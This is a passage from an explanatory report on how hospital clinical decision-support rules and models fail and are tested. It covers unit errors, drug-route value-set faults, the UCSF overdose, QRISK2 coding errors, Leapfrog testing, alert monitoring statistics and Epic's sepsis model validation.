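| Move between computer environments | 7 | Staff accidentally put an unfinished rule into live use |
| New value or unit | 6 | The record system switched from pounds to kilograms |
| Failure of an external service | 4 | A drug-classification service stopped working |
| Alert text that did not match the logic | 3 | The text referred to the problem list, but the rule also counted past visits |
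| Rule switched on or off wrongly | 2 | Nobody switched on the yearly flu-vaccine reminder because the person responsible was on leave |
| Shared component changed | 1 | A correction to a value set for one rule broke another rule |

The researchers were surprised by how many faults arose when rules were moved between copies of a record system. Hospitals usually keep separate copies for writing rules, testing them and treating patients. A rule can work in the test copy and fail in the live one because, for example, someone moved the rule but not its value set. Several organisations had to rebuild each rule by hand in every copy, and could make a new mistake each time.

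Of the 68 malfunctions, 37 had been present since the rule's launch and 31 began later. In 33 cases the rule fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it didn't fire when it should have. In another 14 it fired at the right time but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, and in three it slowed down the record system.

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions. Reviews of alert counts revealed 17, while testing and reviews of override comments revealed five each. Staff found two more by checking how often doctors used the codes that rules relied on. They found another during a demonstration and the last while investigating something else. Most of the organisations tested their rules before launch, but fewer checked them afterwards.

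### Why silent failures are undercounted

The 2018 figures show nearly twice as many wrong alerts as missing ones, but they may understate the share that were missing. More than half of the cases came from users, who are much better placed to notice a wrong alert. A doctor who sees a mammogram recommended for a baby boy knows that something is broken. To notice a missing reminder, the doctor has to remember that the reminder exists and that this patient qualifies for it.

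One of the 68 cases comes close to a natural experiment. A hospital used an outside service to judge whether doctors' orders for scans were appropriate, which normally generated more than 1,000 alerts a day. A connection fault cut that to zero for four days. According to Wright and colleagues, the hospital received no complaints and learned of the fault only because automated monitoring detected the drop. In Boston, users reported both of the noisy malfunctions almost immediately but neither of the silent ones.

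If wrong alerts are only twice as likely to be noticed as missing ones, the 18 silent cases should count as 36, more than the 33 cases of wrong alerts. Nobody knows the true ratio, but two seems low given the Boston evidence.

Silent faults also last longer. Suppose silent and noisy faults begin equally often, but the silent ones last 850 days, like the lead reminder's, and the noisy ones 19 days, like the antiplatelet alert's. About 98% of the faults in progress on an average day would be silent. Each duration comes from a single case, so the percentage is only an illustration. Still, a hospital that hears mostly about unwanted alerts shouldn't conclude that most of its broken rules are noisy.

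Complaints may also fail to reach anyone who can act on them. The Boston team found that users often knew about malfunctions, but software developers and the hospital's safety leaders mostly did not.

### Wrong units, words for numbers and eye drops

The switch from pounds to kilograms is a simple example of an input failure. A child who weighs 44 pounds weighs 20 kilograms. If the record system starts storing 20 and a rule still treats the number as pounds, the rule will calculate a dose limit for a nine-kilogram baby. It may then flag appropriate prescriptions for every child in the hospital.

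The same confusion can affect one patient at a time. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a 17-month-old girl whose record listed her weight as 25 kilograms instead of 25 pounds (11.3 kilograms). Doctors calculated her antibiotic dose from that weight and prescribed 225 milligrams instead of 113. Her mother, a medical student, noticed the error in the discharge papers the next day. A correctly working rule that checked the dose against the recorded weight would have accepted it.

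Laboratories sometimes send words where a rule needs a number. If blood cells break in the sample tube, the potassium result may be "specimen hemolyzed" instead of 4.0. Wright and colleagues found rules that malfunctioned on such results, and others that malfunctioned on results outside the measurable range, such as "not detected". The effect depends on a programming detail that the rule's author may never have considered. The software might crash, skip the rule, or treat "specimen hemolyzed" as not below 3.3 and show no low-potassium warning. A fail-closed rule would display a message that there was no usable result.

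Drugs cause a subtler problem, because many come in more than one form. Cyclosporine capsules suppress the immune system after a transplant, and patients who take them need regular blood tests. Cyclosporine eye drops treat dry eyes and barely enter the blood, so patients who use them don't need those tests. But a value set that lists drugs by ingredient will include both forms.

Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases of this kind. In six, the software flagged people it should have left alone:

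- Patients using cyclosporine eye drops set off reminders for blood tests.
- Antibiotic eye drops set off warnings about heart rhythm.
- Skin-numbing medicines set off a warning about combining anaesthetics.
- Steroid creams set off duplicate-drug alerts when a doctor prescribed steroid tablets.
- A tool for recruiting people on several blood-pressure drugs counted minoxidil, which some of them were using for hair loss.
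- A tool for deciding who should get early COVID-19 vaccines treated steroid injections into a joint as long-term immune suppression.

In the other three cases, alerts did not fire for patients who should have set them off. Several organisations had a reminder to give certain cardiac patients beta-blockers, which protect the heart. The rule skipped anyone already taking one, and its value set included timolol, a beta-blocker used as eye drops for glaucoma. Another alert was supposed to detect patients on two anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots), but it missed a patient receiving both tablets and injections because a general setting turned off duplicate warnings for drugs given by different routes.

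The remaining case involved varenicline, a tablet that helps people stop smoking. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the spray was automatically added to one organisation's list of stop-smoking drugs. The reminder to offer smokers help with quitting then stopped appearing for those prescribed the spray. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking the list.

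Such a fault is noisy or silent depending on whether the value set contains too many drugs or too few, and whether the rule applies to people who take the drug or to people who don't.

| | Rule applies to patients taking the drug | Rule applies to patients not taking the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A drug is missing from the list | Alert goes silent (amiodarone) | Alert fires wrongly (antiplatelet drugs) |
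| An extra drug is on the list | Alert fires wrongly (cyclosporine eye drops) | Alert goes silent (timolol eye drops) |

A hospital could use this table to decide which value sets to check most carefully. Users will probably report the faults that cause wrong alerts. In three of the nine cases, staff found the problem by reading comments from people overriding the alert, one of whom wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" When a fault keeps an alert from firing, there are no override comments to read.

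### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

In 2013 a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient 39 antibiotic tablets at once, when the correct dose was one. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at the university, confirmed the error in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) and made the case the centre of his book, *The Digital Doctor*.

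The tablet was Septra, a brand of the antibiotic in the Philadelphia trial of nearly hard stops. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), a review of the book, explains how the order went wrong. A pharmacist asked the resident (a junior doctor) to change her order to 160 milligrams, or one tablet. The order screen accepted either a total dose in milligrams or a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the hospital had set it to default to whichever unit the doctor had last used, which was milligrams per kilogram. The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose, and the computer multiplied it by the patient's weight.

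A dose of 160 milligrams per kilogram, given in 160-milligram tablets, is one tablet for each kilogram of body weight. The order came to 38½ tablets, which implies the patient weighed about 38.5 kilograms.

Alerts should have caught the overdose, but PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) attributes it largely to advice the resident had received from colleagues to "just ignore the alerts". A robot then filled the order without a pharmacist preparing it. The nurse thought the dose looked large and considered asking a senior nurse, who was busy. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she instead scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the computer confirmed that the patient should have 39 tablets. Hours later the patient had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

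The robot and the barcode scanner both relied on the order, so they could detect a difference between the order and the tablets but not a wrong number in the order itself. Although the hospital seemed to have several layers of protection, the scanner therefore added none against this error. The scan may even have done harm, because the nurse had doubts until it appeared to settle them.

This was an input failure followed by an override. The computer multiplied correctly but used the wrong unit. You could also call the default a specification gap, since its designers should have foreseen that a doctor correcting an order might switch units. A maximum dose that nobody could click past would have stopped the order, though the delayed treatments in Philadelphia show that hard stops also carry risks.

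### QRISK2: a sound model with the wrong codes

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. It is a model learned from British general practice data, and doctors apply a simple rule to its output. Since 2014, NICE has recommended offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to people whose risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes don't help or aren't suitable. Before that, the threshold was 20%.

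Many English general practices used the QRISK2 calculator inside SystmOne, a record system made by the company TPP. The calculator could take its inputs from the patient's record. But QRISK2 used Read 2 medical codes and SystmOne used CTV3, so TPP needed a table to translate between them. TPP told Digital Health, in *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), that the calculator had lacked some codes before TPP added it to SystmOne, and that translation errors had then made the problem worse.

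If the table omits a code for, say, an irregular heartbeat, the calculator treats a patient with that code as not having the condition and gives a risk that is too low. Other mistakes can raise the score. The UK regulator of medicines and medical devices confirmed that code-mapping errors had occurred and that scores could have been too high or too low (MHRA, 2016).

TPP identified the fault in April 2016 and fixed it in June, after the tool had been temporarily disabled. In a letter reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, the health service warned doctors that scores since 2009 might be wrong. The fault did not affect doctors who had cleared the form and typed in the facts themselves, which is the kind of typing MYCIN's users had disliked.

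TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Most of the errors were small, and MHRA judged the overall risk to be low. A small error matters mainly when it moves someone across a treatment threshold. A patient with a true risk of 12% and a recorded risk of 9% would not have qualified for a statin in 2013 with either figure. After NICE lowered the threshold in 2014, the same error could have prevented that patient from being offered one.

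Fixing the software didn't correct past scores. Doctors could recalculate a patient's risk only from current data, so a change might reflect the patient's age or a new illness rather than the fault. Patients who had started taking statins were even harder to assess, because the drug had lowered their cholesterol. The health service advised doctors to tell these patients that their correct untreated score was unknown, and to let them decide whether to keep taking the drug.

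NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient whose record they reviewed. For 270,000 patients, that would total about £1.8 million. Practices had until 31 October 2017, more than 16 months after the repair, to start any necessary treatment.

The calculator kept producing plausible percentages, so a doctor could have spotted a wrong one only by working out the risk separately, which the calculator was meant to make unnecessary. If it had stopped working, doctors would have complained within hours.

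### Which kind of failure dominates

The lead reminder failed because somebody broke it. Its design was sound, its data were good, and no change in medicine or codes had affected it, so the failure wasn't a specification gap, an input failure or staleness. Such cases need another category, errors in building or handling a rule, in which the rule that runs isn't the one its author designed.

| Case | Kind of failure | Visible effect | Duration |
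|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone reminder | Staleness | Gradual loss of alerts | 39 months |
| Lead-test reminder | Building or handling error | No alerts | 850 days |
| Software clean-up | Staleness | Excess alerts | A few days |
| Antiplatelet reminder | Input failure | Excess alerts | 19 days |
| Varenicline nasal spray | Staleness | Missing alerts | Not reported |
| Eight other medication-route cases | Specification gap | Wrong alerts or selections in six, missing alerts in two | Not reported |
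| San Francisco overdose | Input failure, then override | 39 tablets | Hours |
| QRISK2 | Input failure | Plausible but wrong scores | Up to seven years |

The patients' records were correct in the medication-route cases, so these were not input failures. Most of the faults were in value sets, which are part of the rule. Of these, only the varenicline list had been correct at first, and it became outdated when the nasal spray came on the market.

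These are the cases researchers and journalists found worth describing, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind is. The 68 cases from 2018 are a better guide. The grouping below is based on the causes Wright and colleagues assigned.

| Kind of failure | Causes included | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Building or handling error | Build errors, moves between environments, mismatched text, wrong switching | 26 (38%) |
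| Staleness | New codes, software defects, changed shared component | 21 (31%) |
| Specification gap | Conceptualization errors | 11 (16%) |
| Input failure | New values or units, external services | 10 (15%) |

Errors in building and handling rules are the largest group, and staleness is the largest of the three original categories. Staleness leads only because it includes ten software defects, which are counted there because they almost always appeared during upgrades, when the software changed around a working rule. Without them, staleness and specification gaps would have 11 cases each, and input failures would have 10. Changes of unit could also count as staleness, which would raise its total to 27. The order is therefore uncertain, but flawed medical reasoning clearly accounts for only a minority of the known malfunctions. Most happened because someone made a slip or something changed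 elsewhere in the system.

These numbers are limited evidence because the sites reported voluntarily and many of the cases came from what staff happened to remember. The study also left out most faults that hospitals caught before launch, so it understates how often people make mistakes when writing rules. Specification gaps may be especially hard to see, because an alert that has been wrong since its first day causes no sudden change on a graph, and a doctor may mistake it for an ordinary bad alert. The researchers didn't know how many rules the 14 sites were running, so they couldn't calculate a failure rate.

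Based on the Boston review, at least two of one hospital's 201 active alerts, about 1%, had failed silently for more than two years. This rough lower limit excludes any alert that had never worked.

By April 2022, the medical literature contained only 28 articles describing malfunctions in rule-based decision support, covering 130 malfunctions in total. Only 29 of the 130 descriptions (22%) mentioned the possible effect on patients. None of the malfunctions involved the newer standards-based systems, such as those using CDS Hooks. It seems more likely that few people had looked for malfunctions in these systems than that the systems were more reliable. They had been in use for less time, and they depend on more outside services of the kind that failed in Boston.

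## 2008 to 2026: testing, monitoring and retiring rules

Hospitals that wait for complaints hear mostly about rules that fire too often. To find rules that have stopped firing, hospitals have to test the software on cases with known answers or check whether alerts still appear as often as they should. Hospitals also need a way to retire alerts that work as designed but no longer help anyone.

### Dangerous orders for invented patients

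The best-known test in the US comes from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation that rates hospitals on safety. Hospitals have taken it since 2009 as part of Leapfrog's voluntary annual survey. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, describe how it works:

1. A member of staff downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and test results, and admits them to the hospital's live record system.
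2. A clinician orders drugs for them. Many of the orders are dangerous, and almost all of those come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died.
3. The clinician notes whether the system warned about each order or blocked it.
4. The hospital enters these responses and receives a score, which is the share of dangerous orders that produced a warning or a block.

A hospital could score 100% by warning about everything, so the test also includes harmless orders. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on harmless orders or take longer than six hours to finish the test, but this happens to fewer than 1% of hospitals a year.

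| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks (such as allergies and drug interactions) | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks (such as age, diagnosis and laboratory results) | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergy checks alone | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Diagnosis checks alone | 20.4% | 33.2% |

In 2018, the average hospital let about 34 of every 100 dangerous orders through without a warning. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so the two columns cover different groups. Classen and colleagues suspect that hospitals that volunteer for the test care more about safety than the rest. If so, the true national figure was worse.

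*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) puts recent scores at about 75%, without specifying a year. At that rate, one dangerous order in four would still get through. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Leapfrog has dropped the allergy checks because hospitals did so well on them, and has merged some other categories, so old and new scores aren't strictly comparable.

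Higher scores seem to go with safer care. Co and colleagues report that a 2013 study found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every five-point rise in the score. But this can't all be cause and effect. At that rate, the improvement in scores between 2009 and 2018 would have eliminated almost three-quarters of preventable drug injuries, yet Classen and colleagues describe medication safety problems as still unacceptably common. Careful hospitals probably score well and also prevent injuries in other ways.

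The test counts a warning as a success even if a real doctor would have dismissed it. It also covers only drug orders, so it could not have detected the broken lead-test reminder in Boston.

### The same rules, installed differently

Co and colleagues ran a version of the Leapfrog test on Medi-Span, a commercial library of drug rules, before any hospital had changed the library's settings. Medi-Span scored 94%. Hospitals using the same library in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%.

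| Type of dangerous order | Library as supplied | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Dangerous drug interaction | 100% | 78% |
| Wrong route, such as injection into the wrong place | 50% | 95.3% |
| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |

Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the 94% makes the product look better than it is. That figure came from a version that displayed every possible alert, which would bring back the many warnings that clinicians override. Some of the difference is therefore due to hospitals sensibly turning alerts off. The missing warnings for potentially fatal orders are harder to defend, since a hospital would have little reason to turn those off deliberately.

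Hospitals did better than the library on wrong routes, often without using alerts. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is safe to give into a vein but not into the spinal fluid, so some hospitals removed the spinal option from the order menu instead of relying on an alert that doctors could override. Removing an option works only when no patient could need it, and some patients might need the warfarin combination in Philadelphia.

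### Retesting after a change

A hospital that takes the Leapfrog test every January could have a rule break in February and not find out for eleven months. Regression testing can shorten that delay. Staff save a set of invented cases with the correct answers, and software reruns them after every change to see whether any answer is different. For the kidney warning about drug X, the set might begin like this:

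| Kidney function (eGFR) | Order | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Drug X tablets | Warning |
| 31 | Drug X tablets | No warning |
| 29 | Drug X skin cream | No warning |
| No result on file | Drug X tablets | Message that there is no recent result |

The test cases on either side of 30 would reveal a mistyped limit, and the skin cream case would reveal a value set that was too broad. A similar test with a fictional two-year-old patient would have revealed the fault in the lead-test reminder as soon as someone ran it.

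But a test can pass while the real alert fails. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes an example at Oregon Health and Science University. The hospital wanted doctors to order enoxaparin, an injection that prevents blood clots, through a form that recorded who was managing the treatment. It put a dummy entry for the drug in the order menu. Selecting it triggered an alert that sent the doctor to the form.

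During routine maintenance in 2015, pharmacy staff added the real drug to the menu. Doctors began choosing it, and the alert went from firing 60 to 100 times a month to fewer than 10, although the rule hadn't changed. A regression test that ordered the dummy would still have passed, because it would no longer have been ordering what doctors ordered.

For a dependency check, the hospital keeps a list of the codes, value sets, departments and outside services that each rule uses. Before staff change any of these, they search the list for affected rules. For example, a search for amiodarone's old code would have found the thyroid reminder that relied on it.

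The list has to be complete, which is difficult when staff maintain it by hand. The Oregon hospital already had a system for notifying analysts about changes that might affect their rules. Its blood cancer clinic also had an alert for missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. The alert still stopped firing in 2014 because its rule named a department that no longer existed in the software.

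Kassakian and colleagues consider it unrealistic to retest every rule whenever another part of the record system changes, because such changes are so frequent. Automated testing weakens that objection, but someone still has to write the test cases and update them when medical practice changes.

### Watching how often an alert fires

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict what will break. The hospital records how often each alert normally fires and investigates when the number looks wrong. Kassakian and colleagues used four tests from industrial quality control, where the standard deviation (SD) measures the usual spread around the average. The tests raise an alarm if:

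- one count is more than 3 SDs from the average;
- two of three consecutive counts are more than 2 SDs from it, on the same side;
- eight or more consecutive counts fall on the same side of it; or
- six or more counts rise or fall steadily.

Suppose an alert fires 100 times on an average weekday. If the firings are independent, the SD is about 10, the square root of the average. The normal range under the 3-SD test is then 70 to 130, and the 2-SD limits are 80 and 120.

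| Day | Expected | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 104 | Normal |
| Tuesday | 100 | 78 | Below 80, but only once |
| Wednesday | 100 | 91 | Normal |
| Thursday | 100 | 77 | Alarm: two of three days below 80 |
| Friday | 100 | 58 | Alarm: below 70 |

Adding tests catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. A healthy alert's daily count falls outside the 3-SD limits by chance on about 0.27% of days. For a hospital with 200 alerts, that is a false alarm roughly every two days. Eight counts in a row on one side of the average occur by chance about once every 255 days for each alert, which adds nearly one false alarm a day across all 200. The analysts who monitor the alerts can then develop alert fatigue themselves.

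### Why slow decay escapes

Many simple detectors compare today's alert count with the recent average. They are good at finding sudden changes, but they can miss a gradual decline like that of the amiodarone reminder.

Suppose an alert fires 100 times a day and its daily count falls by one every five days, so it reaches zero after 500 days. A detector compares each day's count with the average of the previous 28 days. Because that average is falling too, it is only about three firings higher than the day's expected count. At first, a day's count must be about 30 below the average to trigger an alarm. The required drop shrinks as the average falls, but once the average is below nine, the lower limit is negative and no count can fall below it. The alert can therefore disappear completely, and any alarm along the way would be mostly due to chance.

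The remedy is to compare new counts with a fixed baseline from a period when someone had checked that the alert was working. Adding counts over longer periods also helps, because random variation partly cancels out. At 100 firings a day, a 30-day total should be about 3,000, with an SD of 55 and a lower limit of about 2,836. The fading alert would produce about 2,907 firings in the first 30 days and 2,727 in the next 30, so this check would detect a decline after two months that would otherwise go undetected.

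A new clinic or a change in the patients will make a fixed baseline wrong. Staff then have to reset it, and resetting it automatically every month turns it back into a moving average. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compared six models more elaborate than either of these, including one that looks for a point at which an alert's underlying rate changed.

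In Oregon, Kassakian and colleagues examined five years of data on 226 alerts. One researcher inspected graphs of the data and picked out 21 odd patterns. Four were malfunctions that neither users nor analysts had noticed. Eight had innocent explanations, and the team couldn't explain the other nine, partly because the record system had overwritten earlier versions of the rules.

The statistical tests were suitable for 154 of the alerts. They flagged 18 of the 19 with odd patterns, for a sensitivity of 95%, and 44 others, for a PPV of 29%. But these figures assume the researcher's visual judgment was correct. Only 3 of the 62 flagged alerts (5%) had confirmed malfunctions, and another 8 were among the unexplained cases. Still, 62 alerts to investigate over five years is about one a month, which seems a reasonable workload for finding faults that had gone unnoticed for years.

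The tests didn't work on the fourth malfunction, a flu-vaccine reminder that staff had forgotten to switch on for two winters. An alert that is meant to be off for half the year needs a seasonal baseline, or a calendar entry reminding staff to switch it on.

Monitoring also can't reveal that an alert has been wrong since its launch. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in one alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Errors in design and construction were the most common causes, and the team traced them mainly through clinicians' comments and chart reviews.

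### Forty-seven recommended practices

CIRCLE Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarises an attempt by Wright, Ash and colleagues to agree on what hospitals should do. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's responses. Twenty-eight experts took part in the first round and 25 in the second, narrowing 72 candidate practices to 47, in seven categories.

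The researchers describe the 47 practices as an ideal that not every hospital can afford. The most thorough monitoring, for example, requires a data warehouse, a separate database built for analysis. Experienced people recommend these practices, but the researchers didn't test whether hospitals that follow them have fewer malfunctions.

### The Mayo Clinic's eleven alerts

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, looked for its most troublesome alerts in data from January to June 2023. The team left out drug interaction and allergy warnings and examined about 1,500 other alerts that interrupted staff in hospital. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

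The largest source was an alert for doctors, shown when nobody had verified a new patient's home medications. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors shared the task, so the alert interrupted doctors who opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, based on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission. It appeared 141,431 times, and nurses took no action 98% of the time.

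A panel of more than 30 experts reviewed the worst alerts in one session, but it didn't recognise one that had risen sharply in April 2023. The alert warned when a patient with an infection wasn't under the right isolation precautions. Technical staff found no fault in its logic. Interviews revealed that the increase had followed the end of universal masking for COVID-19, and that the alert was originally meant for infection-control staff. Someone had later extended it to bedside nurses, who felt the task wasn't theirs.

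The team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them. It gave no before-and-after figures, so the programme is better evidence of how to find bad alerts than of how much fixing them helps. Its method was also weak at finding silent failures because it ranked alerts by overrides. An alert's frequency had to at least double or halve to count as a changing trend, so the method could easily miss a slow decline.

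### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned the review of old alerts into a competition called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of about three months each in 2020. The hospital had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted only 9.1% of the alerts that interrupted them.

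Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff each chose one or more alerts to investigate. They checked each alert's logic and how often colleagues accepted it, read the medical evidence and spoke to people who received the alert. They could then propose changes, test them and measure the effect. They earned more points for complex or burdensome alerts, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and a gift card.

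| Result | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 84 |
| Switched off | 10 |
| Modified | 42 |
| Left unchanged | 32 |

The changes cut alert firings by 71,227 a week, or about 15%, after adjustment for the pandemic and other outside causes. One unnecessary alert about chronic care accounted for 40,813 of these, or 57%. A primary care doctor without the hospital's certification for building alerts identified it. A hospital with less time could probably get much of the benefit by starting with the few alerts that fire most often.

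Some improvements kept the information but removed the interruption. For example, one participant replaced a pop-up about children's blood pressure with a marker beside the reading. McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts fired, not patients' health. One prize was for the largest reduction in clicks, which could tempt someone to remove a useful alert, although staff had to discuss proposed changes with clinical leaders and follow the hospital's usual approval process.

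Vanderbilt continued its monthly reviews of alerts with low acceptance rates. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a later project there that used a model trained on data about when users dismissed alerts to generate suggested changes to the rules. The suggestions that experts approved could have cut alert firings by 9.3%. Expert review was essential because the suggestions from such a model can include removing a good alert that busy clinicians ignore.

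### Who is responsible for a rule

Several organisations can contribute to a single warning, and each controls a different part of it.

| Organisation | What it controls | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content supplier | Drug pairs, dose limits and other medical content | The library doesn't cover some dangerous routes |
| Record vendor | The software that stores the data and runs the rules | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
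| Hospital | Local codes, its own rules, and which alerts to display | Nobody switches on the flu reminder |

What a hospital itself does seems to affect its Leapfrog score most. Co and colleagues found that, among hospitals using Medi-Span, the choice of record vendor explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. In 2024, scores ranged from 26% to 89% within one group of 16 hospitals that all used the same record vendor and drug library. Differences in how staff carried out the test may explain some of that range, but probably not most of it.

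Responsibility for alerts can also be unclear inside a hospital. At Mayo, it was unclear which clinician should look after an alert once it was in use, so the team recommended naming an owner for each. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), based on interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital, found that the people who govern alerts had different priorities from those who receive them. It called for more resources to maintain and retire alerts, and for users to be involved in both.

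### What US regulators require

US regulation focuses more on products than on how hospitals run them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. Broadly, the exemption covers software that gives clinicians recommendations based on ordinary medical information and lets them review the reasons independently. A drug warning with a clear explanation is therefore often exempt, but a risk score may not be if its workings are hidden. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

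In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption and relaxed its approach to software that offers only one recommendation. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions.

The 2024 federal transparency rule from ONC, the agency that certifies record software, requires certified software to give users information about the decision support it supplies. For a written rule, this includes the developer, the supporting evidence and the revision dates. For a predictive model, it also includes how the developer trained and tested the model. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider reduction in certification rules.

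Certification covers a vendor's product, not each hospital's version of it. Co and colleagues report that the programme's checks after installation were never effective. Since 2022, the agency that runs Medicare has required hospitals to confirm each year that they have reviewed a set of federal safety guides. The guides include the Leapfrog test, but a hospital can meet the requirement without passing it.

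## 2018 to 2026: sepsis prediction models and the rules around them

Hospitals can test a hand-written rule by checking whether it does what its author intended. Nobody writes down what a learned model should do for each patient, so hospitals have to compare its predictions with what happened later. Researchers have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. The paper also cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality, which is why hospitals want an early warning.

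The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes. People decide what the model should predict and what happens when a score is high, so the whole system is a hybrid safeguard.

| Choice made by hand | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as sepsis, and when it starts | Epic in training, researchers in testing | Billing codes in version 1 |
| Which patients get a score | Mainly the hospital | Ward patients but not emergency patients |
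| Which score triggers an alert | The hospital, with advice from Epic | 6 or above |
| When an alert can repeat | The hospital | Not again for eight hours |
| What the alert asks for | The hospital | Open a set of sepsis orders or give a reason not to |

Aquino reports in the magazine *CAP Today* that one hospital set its sepsis alert to appear at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. The clinician could open the sepsis orders or record that the symptoms didn't fit, that the patient needed more assessment, or that treatment had already started.

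When a sepsis prediction system fails, the fault may lie in the model's score or in choices about how to use it, such as the alert threshold. A hospital can change a threshold in an afternoon, but fixing a bad score requires retraining the model, and retraining won't help if the model is learning to predict the wrong outcome.

### How version 1 worked

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It used penalized logistic regression, which turns facts about a patient into a probability in two steps:

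1. Multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results: z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …
2. Convert the total to a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The penalty makes large weights costly during training, so the model relies less on patterns that appeared in the data by chance.

Suppose a patient starts with z = −4, which gives a risk of 1.8%. A fast pulse adds 1 to z, raising the risk to 4.7%. If a doctor then orders antibiotics, and the order adds another 1.5, the risk rises to 18%. These weights are invented, but version 1 did use antibiotic orders as a predictor. With an alert threshold of 6%, the alert would appear only after the doctor had decided to treat an infection.

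Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, using billing codes to identify sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who studied the model, objected that billing practices differ between hospitals and between services. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

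The model was therefore learning to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. If everyone missed a case and nobody billed for it, that patient would appear in the training data as free of sepsis, even though a warning would be most useful for such patients.

An early test showed a problem with timing. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, examined 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals. One of the researchers worked for Epic. The model had an AUROC of 0.73 for sepsis identified by diagnosis codes, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing early warning score. At a threshold of 5, the model's PPV was 44%. But patients' scores reached that threshold a median of seven hours after the first blood draw for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

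The PPV of 44% also depended on how common sepsis was. Based on diagnosis codes, 18% of these hospitalizations involved sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a hospital with a sepsis rate of 7% would have had a PPV of about 20%.

### The Michigan validation and Epic's reply

Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a larger test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. The team defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and counted only scores from before sepsis began.

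The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

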